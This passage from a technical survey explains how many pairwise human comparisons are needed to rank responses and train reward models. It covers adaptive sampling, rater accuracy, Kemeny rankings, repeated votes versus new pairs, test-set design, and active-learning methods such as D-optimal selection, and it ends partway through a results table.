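Finding the exact top ten takes only slightly more comparisons than finding the best item, because in both cases an adaptive schedule soon stops sampling items that are far from the cutoff. Finding an approximate top ten takes fewer comparisons than finding the exact best item, which still has to be separated from the second best.

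An adaptive schedule has almost no advantage here for finding the full ranking. Katariya and colleagues point out that if the scores are evenly spaced, every item needs about the same number of comparisons, which is what equal sampling provides. To find the exact top ten, equal sampling would still need about as many comparisons as for the full ranking, while the adaptive schedule would need roughly one-thirtieth as many.

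Katariya and colleagues collected 6,000 judgements of which of two Chicago street images looked safer, fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 100 images and simulated further judgements from those scores. The number of comparisons needed for a full ranking is roughly the sum of the inverse squared differences between neighbouring Borda scores, which was 322 million. At $0.50 per comparison, the ranking would cost on the order of $160 million. Active Ranking and quicksort put no more pairs in the right order than random sampling did.

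Dividing the same images into fifths was more practical. For this the team developed LUCBRank, which samples the two items most likely to be on the wrong side of each boundary between groups: the item above the boundary with the lowest lower confidence bound and the item below it with the highest upper bound. LUCBRank made fewer errors than quicksort, even though quicksort had the advantage of assuming, correctly, that the Bradley–Terry model was true. It also needed only a third to half as many comparisons as Active Ranking.

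In *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues (2018) tested approximate top-k selection with scores from a survey about environmental proposals for New York City. Their algorithm looked for the best 35 of 263 proposals. Allowing it to include up to h wrong ones reduced the number of comparisons by about a factor of h. It needs fewer comparisons because it doesn't try to order the items just above and below the cut, which are the hardest to tell apart and usually the least harmful to confuse.

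The logarithmic factor also depends on how much of the order is required. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume strong stochastic transitivity and that the gap between A and C is at most the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. The factor is ln(1/δ) for their algorithm that finds the exact best item and ln(n/δ) for the one that finds the exact top k, where n is the number of items and δ is the allowed probability of error. With 100 items and a δ of 5%, these factors are 3.0 and 7.6.

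If the developer will accept any k items as long as none of them loses to an excluded item by more than ε, on the order of n ln(k/δ)/ε² comparisons are enough, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The method resembles quicksort in that it picks a random pivot and divides the other items into clearly better, close and clearly worse. It then continues only in the group that contains the boundary between the top k and the rest. If that boundary falls among the close items, the method fills the remaining places with any of them and stops.

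### Raters of unequal accuracy

So far, every comparison has come from a rater drawn at random. If some raters are much more accurate than others, random assignment wastes money. Suppose three of nine raters choose the better response with probability 0.99 and the other six with probability 0.55. The average gap Δ is 0.20 across all nine raters and 0.49 for the three accurate ones. Since the number of comparisons needed grows with 1/Δ², random assignment takes about six times as many comparisons as using only the accurate raters.

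The developer may not know which raters are accurate and has no correct answers to check them against. Wu and colleagues check the raters against the ranking itself. Their algorithm inserts items as Ren and colleagues' does and records who gave each answer. After inserting an item, it treats the item's place as correct and calculates how often each rater's answers agreed with that place. It then drops any rater whose upper confidence bound on accuracy is below another rater's lower bound, and uses the remaining raters to insert the next item.

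With M raters, N items and a tolerance of δ, the algorithm doesn't drop any raters until it has collected 2M² ln(NM/δ) comparisons. For nine raters, 100 items and a tolerance of 5%, that is about 1,600. If M grows more slowly than √N, the total number of comparisons approaches the number needed when the best rater is known from the start. In simulations with three better raters out of nine and 10 to 100 items, the algorithm used almost as few comparisons as one that was given the best rater in advance.

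A developer with 40 contractors would need well over 1,600 items in one ranking for this theory to apply, but a single prompt typically has fewer than ten responses. The developer could in principle pool accuracy estimates across thousands of prompts, but Wu and colleagues don't study this.

A more serious problem is that the algorithm assumes that there is one true order and that every rater is more likely than not to choose correctly on every pair. Under those assumptions, disagreeing with the ranking is evidence of carelessness. If raters differ in taste, the algorithm could drop people merely for disliking rhyming answers. Pairs with an obvious answer and repeated pairs are a safer way to find careless raters.

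### The order with the fewest disagreements

When majority preferences form a cycle, there is no majority order, but a Kemeny ranking is still well defined. It is the order that minimises total disagreement, which is the share of raters who prefer the lower-ranked response, summed over all pairs. In the cycle from the first section, A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 55%. The order A, B, C has a disagreement of 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.55 = 1.35. The next best orders, B, C, A and C, A, B, each have 1.45, so A, B, C is the Kemeny ranking. If there is no cycle, the Kemeny ranking is the majority order.

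George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, study how to learn such a ranking from a sample of voters. They show that an estimate can be extremely close to the true win probabilities and still produce the exact reverse of the correct order, because every pair may be almost tied. When this happens, though, both orders have nearly the same disagreement. Their guarantee therefore covers the disagreement rather than the order. For k responses, it requires

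½ × (k(k − 1)/ρ)² × ln(k(k − 1)/δ)

comparisons of every pair, and then the chosen ranking's disagreement is within ρ of the minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

For four responses, ρ = 0.6 and a tolerance of 5%, this comes to about 1,100 comparisons per pair, or nearly 6,600 in total. The number is high partly because the proof adds up the largest plausible errors on all the pairs. In George and Dimitrakakis's experiments, the rankings were closer to the minimum than the bound implied.

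The formula allows the same person to answer the same question more than once. Fewer comparisons are enough if the developer cares only about a fixed group of people and asks each of them at most once about each pair, because every answer removes some of the uncertainty about the group. For a group of 1,000, the requirement falls to about 520 comparisons per pair. For a group of ten, the developer can ask everyone about all six pairs with 60 questions.

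Under the basic guarantee, equal sampling is the best schedule because every pair counts equally towards the disagreement, so there is no reason to favour close pairs. An adaptive schedule becomes useful if each voter's own preferences are transitive. In that case, the share who prefer A to C can't exceed the share who prefer A to B plus the share who prefer B to C. If at most 10% prefer A to B and at most 10% prefer B to C, then at most 20% prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared A and C directly.

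George and Dimitrakakis tested this on synthetic groups of ten voters. When each voter could answer a question only once, schedules that anticipated such inferences needed fewer comparisons than equal sampling. When voters could answer repeatedly, the same schedules often kept selecting pairs that provided little information, and they failed to reach the target within the 6,576 comparisons that equal sampling needed.

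## Should a fixed budget buy more pairs or more ratings of each pair?

A developer who needs the exact order of particular responses has to pay for many comparisons of the ones close in quality. But a reward model will mostly score responses that no rater has seen, so the label on any single training pair can be wrong as long as the votes as a whole show what raters tend to prefer.

Suppose raters prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers 60% of the time. Finding the winner of one such pair with a 5% chance of error takes 67 raters. The developer could instead show 67 different pairs to one rater each. About 27 of the votes would favour the longer answer, and the developer wouldn't know the winner of any pair, but the votes would be just as good evidence that raters like shorter answers. They would also be easier to interpret, because length varies separately from other features,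 such as jokes, across the 67 pairs. The developer couldn't tell from a 40 to 27 vote on a single pair whether raters liked the shorter answer for its length or for the joke in its first line.

The number of different pairs also limits how much a model can learn. If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 features, it takes at least 1,000 different pairs to determine all the weights, no matter how many raters judge each pair.

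### Separate votes and majority labels

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse how much a model gains from repeated labels. They consider n items, each with m yes-or-no labels from different people, and a classifier that uses a weighted sum of features. A reward model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features is a special case. Each item is a response pair, and its features are the differences between the features of the two responses. The probability that a rater prefers the first response is the logistic function of the weighted sum of these differences, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

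The direction of the weight vector (the ratios between the weights) determines how the model orders responses, and its length determines how far apart their scores are. A model can therefore order every pair correctly and still overestimate the strength of every preference.

Cheng and colleagues compare two ways of training. In the first, every vote contributes its own term to the loss. In the second, the developer replaces the m votes on each pair with the majority's choice and trains on the resulting n labels. If raters really do follow the logistic formula and the features are independent and normally distributed, training on separate votes gives an estimated direction with a variance of

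1 / (nm × s² × average of p(1 − p))

along each axis perpendicular to the true direction. Here s is the standard deviation of the true score differences, and the average runs over all pairs. Only the product nm appears, so a second vote on an old pair is worth as much as a first vote on a new one.

With majority labels, the variance falls only in proportion to 1/(n√m). Extra votes almost never change the label on a pair with a clear winner. They matter only on pairs close enough for the majority to be in doubt, and the share of such pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Majority labels also make the score differences too large by a factor that grows with √m, because the model learns how often the majority of m raters prefers a response, and that rate is further from 50% than a single rater's.

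### Nine votes on one pair or one vote on nine pairs

As an example, take score differences with a standard deviation of 2. Two raters then agree 70% of the time, which is close to the rates in the early preference datasets. The formulas give the following results, with the variance relative to the first row:

| Comparisons | Training labels | Variance of the direction | Score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
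| 1,000 pairs, one vote each | 1,000 votes | 1.00 | Correct |
| 1,000 pairs, nine votes each | 1,000 majority labels | 0.30 | 2.7 times too large |
| 1,000 pairs, nine votes each | 9,000 separate votes | 0.11 | Correct |
| 9,000 pairs, one vote each | 9,000 votes | 0.11 | Correct |

At $0.50 per comparison, the first plan costs $500 and the others cost $4,500 each. Reducing each pair's nine votes to a majority label leaves about as much information about the order as 3,300 votes on separate pairs, which would cost about $1,660.

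The trained model predicts a 75–25 split for a pair that raters split 60–40, and a 91–9 split for a pair they split 70–30. In reinforcement learning, this exaggeration has the same effect as dividing the penalty for drifting from the original model by 2.7. In this idealised case, a developer could correct this by dividing all scores by one constant, but finding that constant requires some individual votes.

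Cheng and colleagues find that majority labels lose the most information when raters mostly agree. If every pair were almost tied, the majority of nine votes would still be worth about six separate votes, compared with 3.3 in the example. Cheng and colleagues also prove that the slower √m rate is a limit of the majority labels themselves, so a better training method couldn't overcome it.

### When the model of the raters is wrong

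The tie between the last two rows of the table depends on the logistic formula being exactly right. Suppose a fifth of all votes are random clicks. The better response then never gets more than 90% of the votes, however large the difference in quality, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model its share would approach 100%. The trained weights become a compromise between fitting the easy pairs and fitting the close ones, which depends on which pairs are in the dataset. More votes on the same pairs don't remove this dependence, so in Cheng and colleagues' analysis the variance stops falling as m grows.

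Majority labels are less affected by random clicks. When 90% of votes favour one response, the majority of nine votes favours the other only 0.1% of the time, so majority voting removes most of the random clicks before training. The variance still falls in proportion to 1/√m. Majority labels can be the safer choice for a developer who already has many votes per pair.

This robustness still depends on all raters sharing the same underlying weights and on each being more likely than not to choose the higher-scored response. It covers mistakes about how strongly votes follow the scores, but not opposing preferences, such as when some raters like rhyme and others dislike it.

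The same results favour new pairs when the budget is fixed. If the developer buys B comparisons and puts m on each pair, there are only B/m pairs, and the variance changes with m roughly as follows:

| | Training on separate votes | Training on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic formula right | No change | Grows with √m |
| Logistic formula wrong | Grows with m | Grows with √m |

Repeating votes does not reduce the variance in any of the four cases. These results are growth rates for large m, and the actual loss at m = 9 may be smaller.

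The effective number of correlated judgements gives a more concrete estimate of what repeat votes are worth. Votes on the same pair are correlated if the pair has qualities that the reward model can't represent. Suppose the model predicts a win probability of 0.7 for a group of pairs, but the true probability is 0.9 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half. The true probabilities have a variance of 0.04 and a single vote has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the correlation between two votes on the same pair is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19. Nine votes on one pair are then worth about 3.6 votes on different pairs, and no number of votes on one pair would be worth more than about 5.3.

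This calculation treats a new pair as free apart from the vote. That is nearly true when a language model generates both responses to an existing prompt, but less so when an expert has to write the prompt or an AI agent has to work for hours to produce the responses. If each new pair costs c and each vote costs v, the best number of votes per pair is about

m = √( (c/v) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

When a pair costs $0.05 and a vote costs $0.50, the formula gives 0.65 votes per pair, which means buying one. If the pair costs $5 and the vote price stays the same, it gives 6.5. Developers therefore have good reason to buy repeat votes when pairs are expensive, and they should then keep the votes separate.

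### What experiments with repeated labels found

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on two real datasets and a partly synthetic one. Models trained on majority labels gave less accurate probabilities and made more classification errors than models trained on all the labels. These experiments used classification tasks, as did the others that most systematically varied the number of labels per item.

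Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli drew between 3 and 100 labels at random for each of the 2,179 training pairs, then trained a language model with 86 million parameters to predict the share of labels in each category, known as soft labels. The baseline model learned only the majority's choice. Kohli repeated each condition 25 times, combining five random starts of the model with five draws of the labels.

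One measure was how closely the model's predicted shares matched those of all 100 people on new items. The other was whether the model was most uncertain about the items people disagreed on most. The table gives the improvement over the majority baseline as a percentage of the improvement with all 100 labels.

| Labels per item | Match to the human shares | Recognising disputed items |
|---|---|---|
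| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three labels therefore provided most of the benefit for the first measure, while the second needed 20 to 50. The first measure depends largely on the share of people who choose the most popular answer, which can be estimated fairly well from a few labels. To recognise disputed items, the model also has to learn how large the minorities are. Kohli found a similar pattern in a dataset of conversations that people had labelled safe or unsafe, where three labels gave 90% of the improvement on the first measure and 62% on the second.

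Soft labels barely changed how often the model picked the majority's answer. It did so 77.8% of the time with all 100 labels and 76.9% with majority labels, a difference that could be chance. A developer who only needs to know which of two responses people prefer may therefore gain little from soft labels, although one who needs to know how strong the preference is could gain a lot.

Kohli also tried to imitate soft labels without paying for them, by making every majority label slightly less certain. This moved the predicted shares closer to the human ones, but it didn't help the model recognise disputed items, because every label was adjusted by the same amount.

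These results don't settle how to divide a budget, since Kohli kept the items fixed. Three labels per item required about 6,500 labels in total, while 100 per item required about 218,000. The experiment measured the effect of the extra labels, but not the effect of spending the same money on new sentence pairs.

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) held the budget fixed in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*. They used three dialogue datasets in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance, and predicted how the panel would label the next utterance from some of the votes on the current one. At budgets averaging 0.5 to 2.5 votes per utterance, they compared spreading the votes as evenly as possible with giving three votes to some utterances and none to the rest. Spreading gave better predictions in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was statistically significant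 in 14.

A second experiment helps explain why. Wen and colleagues predicted one person's label for an utterance from other people's labels for it. The first additional label reduced the prediction error (measured by log loss) by 0.583, 0.578 and 0.180 in the three collections. The second reduced it by only 0.221, 0.184 and 0.069, roughly a third as much. At those rates, it is better to give an unlabeled utterance its first label than to give another utterance a second or third.

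They also trained a policy to predict which utterances would benefit most from another vote. It beat spreading votes evenly at every budget in two of the three collections (10 of the 15 combinations), but did no better in the third, where it had little information to predict from.

The 15 wins out of 15 are weaker evidence about reward models than they might seem. The votes were inputs to a forecast rather than training labels, and concentrating them left many utterances with no votes. A preference dataset doesn't need votes on every pair, because the reward model predicts preferences for the rest. A closer test would train reward models on the same number of votes arranged differently. With MultiPref, for example, a developer could compare training on one vote for each of 10,000 pairs with training on four votes for each of 2,500.

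### More pairs or better judgements

The ablations in *Skywork-Reward-V2* train reward models, but they vary how carefully people and language models check each pair rather than how many people vote on it. The ablations used an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs from public sources. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model, while performance kept rising as the team added checked pairs. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 pairs (1.8% of the total), scored higher than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

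In theory, even noisy votes on new pairs add some information, as long as their errors are independent. The errors in the unchecked pairs may not be, which could explain why those pairs seem to contradict the theory. None of the 12 million pairs came with human labels, and many public preference labels come from language models, which can repeat the same mistake millions of times. Adding pairs averages out careless clicks, but not a bias that most of the labels share. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether adding unchecked human comparisons helps.

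It also matters whether the labels are correct. The checking process discarded about 14 million of the final 40 million pairs. When the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of these discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded pairs were evidently useful comparisons with the wrong response marked as chosen.

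In a smaller experiment, the same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs in different ways. The reward model before this step scored 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

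Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance. The gain of 3.2 is much harder to explain by chance. Having language models check the pairs without human examples added only 0.1 points.

A developer with a fixed budget may do better to spend it on a more careful first judgement than on a second vote or another pair, since doubling the gap makes each vote worth about four times as much. However, the table doesn't account for cost, and looking up facts or running code takes longer than reading two responses. The advantage is also likely to be largest for questions with a correct answer, since a rater can't use a search engine to decide which of two poems to prefer.

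### How many raters does a test set need?

Developers also buy comparisons to test models, and there the best number of raters per item depends on what the test measures. The simplest case is an average, such as a system's mean quality score or its win rate. If quality varies between items with variance V and ratings of the same item vary with variance W, the average over n items with m ratings each has variance

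V/n + W/(nm) = (mV + W)/B

where B = nm is the total number of ratings. For a fixed B, this is smallest at m = 1.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this on machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems (counting a human reference translation as a system). Three translators rated every document, which gave nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments. The team drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, then checked whether pairs of studies ranked the systems consistently. A pair of studies counted as stable only if every significant difference between systems in the first had the same direction in the second.

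One rating on each of n documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of n/2 documents, though the study compared only one rating with two and its raters were experienced professionals. Riley and colleagues expect the best choice to depend on whether items or raters vary more. For a simple average of independent ratings, however, single ratings are mathematically better in either case, and the variances determine only how much better.

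How raters were assigned also mattered. Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with unrestricted assignment, at no extra cost. The rankings were more stable because a lenient translator then raised all the systems' scores together. Side-by-side comparisons have this advantage within each pair, since one rater sees both responses.

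Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied seven datasets and found that, for numerical ratings, adding raters per item often did more than adding items to establish a significant difference between models. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to five datasets with categorical labels and again favoured more raters. They found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough, provided each item had more than ten.

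These studies ask whether a model reproduces the whole range of human responses to an item, and a single rating can't show that range. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the first response in every pair. One model correctly predicts 70%, and another predicts 100%. A test could score each model by the average absolute difference between its prediction and the observed share of votes:

| Votes per pair | Error of the model predicting 70% | Error of the model predicting 100% |
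|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

With one vote per pair, the observed share is always 0 or 1, and the wrong model scores better. Adding pairs only makes this wrong result more certain. If the test squares the differences instead, the correct model scores better by 0.21 to 0.30, even with one vote per pair. The log loss used to train reward models also favours the correct probabilities. A developer with only single votes can therefore still test predicted win probabilities with a suitable measure.

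In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) improved on the earlier simulations by accounting for raters' habits. They drew both the human responses and an ideal model's responses from the same recorded ratings, then made a worse model by randomly changing 30% of the responses. For total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 100 raters per item, they checked whether a significance test could identify the better model. The table shows the smallest sufficient budget and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

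| Dataset | Measure | Total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety of conversations) | Accuracy on the most common label | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES | Difference between label shares | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxicity (social media comments) | Accuracy on the most common label | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxicity | Difference between label shares | 1,000 | 20 |

In the more realistic simulation by Pandita and colleagues, the same people rated every conversation, as they had in the original DICES data, and the best number of raters per conversation for label shares was 100. A harsh rater in this setup affects the whole test, and only adding more raters can average that out. When the simulation drew new raters for each conversation, which ignores the habits raters carry from one conversation to the next, the best number fell to 40.

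The rise from 40 to 100 is hard to use for planning because everyone in this simulation rates every item, so the number of raters per item is also the number of people in the study. A developer who gives different pairs to different people can average out raters' habits across 100 people without paying for 100 ratings of any pair. The simulation tested at most 100 raters per item, so the best number could be higher.

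The simulation probably also favours repeats because its worse model is wrong at random, equally often on every item. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 100 per item covers only ten conversations, which can be enough under that assumption. Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of request, and ten conversations would miss most of them. The low number for accuracy on the Toxicity data may partly reflect how few people rated each comment. When Pandita and colleagues kept only five of the 123 raters in DICES, its results came to resemble those for Toxicity.

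### Testing a reward model

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it gives the higher score to the response people chose. Collecting more ratings of each test pair can change this accuracy even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example, where two raters agree 70% of the time, a reward model that orders every pair correctly would match 78% of single votes but 90% of nine-vote majorities. Accuracies from test sets with different numbers of raters per pair are therefore not comparable.

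A developer can find the better of two reward models by looking at the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose raters side with the first model in 60% of comparisons on every such pair. With one vote per pair, a developer who picks the model with more votes needs 67 pairs to have a 5% chance of choosing the wrong model. With the majority of nine votes on each pair, the same error rate takes 11 pairs but 99 votes. Testing only 11 pairs is riskier if the win probability varies between pairs. Repeated ratings are still useful on a small part of the test set, to estimate how much accuracy is possible.

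A test budget can also buy more responses to each prompt. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined whether this helps a test predict how well a language model will perform after optimisation. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true judge. They then optimised a language model against each of the others and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved according to the true judge.

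The team simulated noisy raters with the Bradley–Terry model and kept the number of comparisons fixed. When the language model returned the highest-scoring of several responses, test sets with more responses per prompt predicted its performance better, though with a small budget the benefit faded quickly as responses were added. When the team used reinforcement learning, extra responses gave no clear advantage. Accuracy on a standard benchmark also had a weaker rank correlation with performance under reinforcement learning (0.61) than when the model chose the best of several responses (0.75).

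## Which pairs should raters compare next?

When a developer ranks a fixed set of responses, each vote mainly helps place the two responses in the pair. A reward model scores all responses with shared weights, so the developer can choose pairs that help estimate those weights, even if nobody needs to know which of the two responses is better. Active learning means using the current model to decide which examples people label next. The alternative is to pick pairs at random, which takes no extra work and is surprisingly hard to outperform.

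### The information in one comparison

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights w. Let z be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. The score difference is then w·z, and the Bradley–Terry model gives p = σ(w·z). Let y be 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the vote is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the weights is (y − p)z. At the true weights this slope averages zero, and its variance is

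I = p(1 − p) zzᵀ

This is the Fisher information of the comparison. Entry (i, j) of the matrix zzᵀ is the product of the ith and jth feature differences. Information from independent comparisons adds up, and with enough data the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

The first factor, p(1 − p), favours pairs with an uncertain outcome. It is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and 0.09 when 90% of raters agree. The second factor grows with the square of the distance between the features. The two often conflict, because responses with very different features tend to differ in quality too, which makes the vote predictable. As an example, take a model with two features, accuracy and humour, each with a weight of 1:

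| Pair | Difference in accuracy, humour | Win probability | Information about the balance of the weights | Information about their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near copies | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0 |
| One more accurate, the other funnier | 2, −2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0 |
| One better at both | 2, 2 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.14 |

Raters split evenly on the first two pairs, but the second pair gives 400 times as much information. A close vote is useful only if the two responses are about equally good for different reasons, because the vote then shows how people weigh one feature against another.

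A developer who wants to know how strongly people care about a single feature learns the most from pairs with a score difference of 2.4, where 92% of raters prefer the same response. At a difference of 0.2, the developer would need about 44 times as many comparisons to learn as much.

The formula also implies a limit on how much choosing close pairs can help. Two raters agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is half the disagreement rate. InstructGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, which gives an average of 0.135. An evenly split pair has p(1 − p) = 0.25, so replacing every pair with an evenly split one whose features differ just as much would give at most 1.85 times as much information per comparison. A larger gain would require choosing pairs for their feature differences as well.

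### Optimal design

Information from separate comparisons adds up, so a developer can plan a whole batch together. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the total information matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for the weights. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, for linear regression, the same design achieves both.

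Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended this theorem to prompts with several responses. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each prompt, it computes the feature differences between all pairs of responses.
2. It finds the probabilities of choosing each prompt that maximise the determinant, which is a convex problem and so easy to solve.
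3. It draws prompts with those probabilities, and a person ranks the responses to each.
4. It fits the weights and uses them to order the responses to every prompt.

The design leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so it doesn't depend on votes, and the developer can prepare the whole schedule before hiring raters. With d features, some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 prompts (55 for ten features), however many are available.

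Random selection can do much worse than the optimal design on rare features. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 prompts the two responses differ only in accuracy, and in the last one they differ only in humour. Random selection would assign about one of 1,000 comparisons to the last prompt, while the optimal design would assign it 500. The optimal design's allocation makes sense if a mistake about humour is as serious as any other. But if users ask for jokes only once in a thousand requests, half the comparisons go to 0.1% of the use. Mukherjee and colleagues' guarantee applies to the largest error on any prompt, so a developer who cares about the average error has less reason to abandon random selection.

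### Active Reward Modeling

A neural reward model learns its own features, which change during training. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Active Reward Modeling*, solve this by treating the network's last hidden layer as the features. In each round, their method does the following:

1. It draws 500 prompts with ten responses each and samples 20,000 candidate pairs.
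2. It uses the current reward model to compute each pair's feature difference z and predicted win probability p̂.
3. It selects a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs with a D-optimal rule.
4. A judge labels the batch, and the whole network is retrained on all the labels so far.

Checking every possible batch would take far too long. The method instead calculates how fast the determinant would fall if a pair counted for slightly less, starting from the total information M of all the candidates. The result is proportional to

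p̂(1 − p̂) zᵀM⁻¹z

and the method takes the pairs with the highest values. These have uncertain outcomes and feature differences that are rare among the candidates. Each pair gets its value separately, so a batch can contain several pairs that teach nearly the same thing. That may be one reason why small batches with frequent retraining worked better.

Shen and colleagues compared eight strategies on two Anthropic datasets with responses from three language models. Existing reward models, not people, provided the labels. The two D-optimal variants were the best at ranking 500 responses to a new prompt and at finding a good one among them, and their results varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues show the variants' advantage over random selection in learning curves but don't state how many labels it saved. They recommend varied pairs with moderate differences in predicted reward.

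### Concentrating on pairs whose order is in doubt

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty even where it no longer affects the ranking. Suppose the model predicts a score difference of 3 for one pair, give or take 2, and a difference of 0.2 for another, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose choosing the pair with the largest

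remaining uncertainty = confidence width − |predicted score difference|

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the second comes next.

Zhao and Jun prove that the new rule can need far fewer comparisons than a G-optimal method. In their example, each of d pairs depends on a separate feature, and all the score differences are 1 except one, which is a small number ε. Up to constants and logarithms, the G-optimal method needs d/ε² comparisons to get every sign right, because it keeps sampling all the pairs equally, while the new rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, those formulas give 10,000 and 200 comparisons.

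The rule was tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using the original human labels. A small language model supplied fixed features, and only the final linear layer was trained. Pairs were selected in batches of 50, and results were averaged over 50 runs. Models trained on the rule's selections predicted held-out choices more accurately than models trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other methods. D-optimal selection started well but then improved slowly, while picking the pairs with the smallest predicted differences started slowly but nearly caught up. Models trained on the rule's selections also chose better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

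The experiment replayed one recorded vote per pair, so it doesn't show how the rule would behave with live raters. The theory also assumes that no pair is exactly tied. If a pair is tied, the predicted difference stays close to zero and the confidence width never reaches zero, so the rule could keep requesting votes on that pair after all the others are settled.

The paper's second algorithm plans comparisons in rounds and drops pairs once their order is clear. If the true score differences are bounded, the main term in its cost is within a constant and logarithmic factors of the theoretical minimum. However, its final confidence bound doesn't hold for adaptively chosen votes, so the developer has to buy a fresh vote for every comparison in the main rounds.

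### Swiss tournaments

If the model's only information about the items is their labels, the feature differences drop out of the formula, and only p(1 − p) distinguishes one pair from another. The Swiss InfoGain method of Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos uses this quantity to run a tournament. The first round pairs items at random. In each later round, the method updates the scores, pairs items so that p(1 − p) is as large as possible, and discards pairs with a predictable result. It stops when no informative pairs are left.

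The paper tested the method on 100 items with simulated votes. In one experiment with about 550 comparisons, the method's estimated scores correlated more closely with the true scores than those of a method that compared all 4,950 pairs. In another, it used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 random pairs to do better. The paper describes this as 86% greater data efficiency.

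That saving is too large for better pairing alone to explain. On the paper's scale, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, p(1 − p) averages about 0.17 for random pairs and can't exceed 0.25, so ideal pairing would save about a third of the comparisons. The rest of the saving probably comes from how the baseline turned votes and ties into scores, and fitting scores better to the same random pairs might close most of the gap.

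A tournament also needs the same responses to appear in many rounds, but in a typical preference dataset each response appears in only one pair. Raters would have to wait for one round's results before starting the next.

### ActiveUltraFeedback and upper confidence bounds

Several selection methods come from research on dueling bandits, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses two options, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best option. A standard method computes each pair's confidence interval from the votes on that pair alone. *Preference is More than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li) also uses votes on similar pairs, without assuming a Bradley–Terry model.

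Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, share information through a neural network. For each prompt, 30 language models write a response. A group of small networks then predicts each response's reward, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. Adding a multiple of the spread to the average gives an upper bound on the reward, and subtracting it gives a lower bound. The highest plausible probability that A beats B is then

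upper bound on P(A beats B) = σ(upper(A) − lower(B))

DeltaUCB, one of two new methods, selects the pair with the largest upper bound on the difference in quality, so it favours pairs whose responses could differ greatly. The other, Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS), draws two random sets of plausible rewards and pairs the response with the highest reward in one set with the response with the lowest reward in the other. After each batch, the networks train on the new labels.

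The labels came from a large language model that rated each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The team used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses over rejected ones without a separate reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. Differences below about 0.8 points for fine-tuning and 2 points for reward models could be noise.

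| Method | Pair it selects | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +4.6 | +27.8 |
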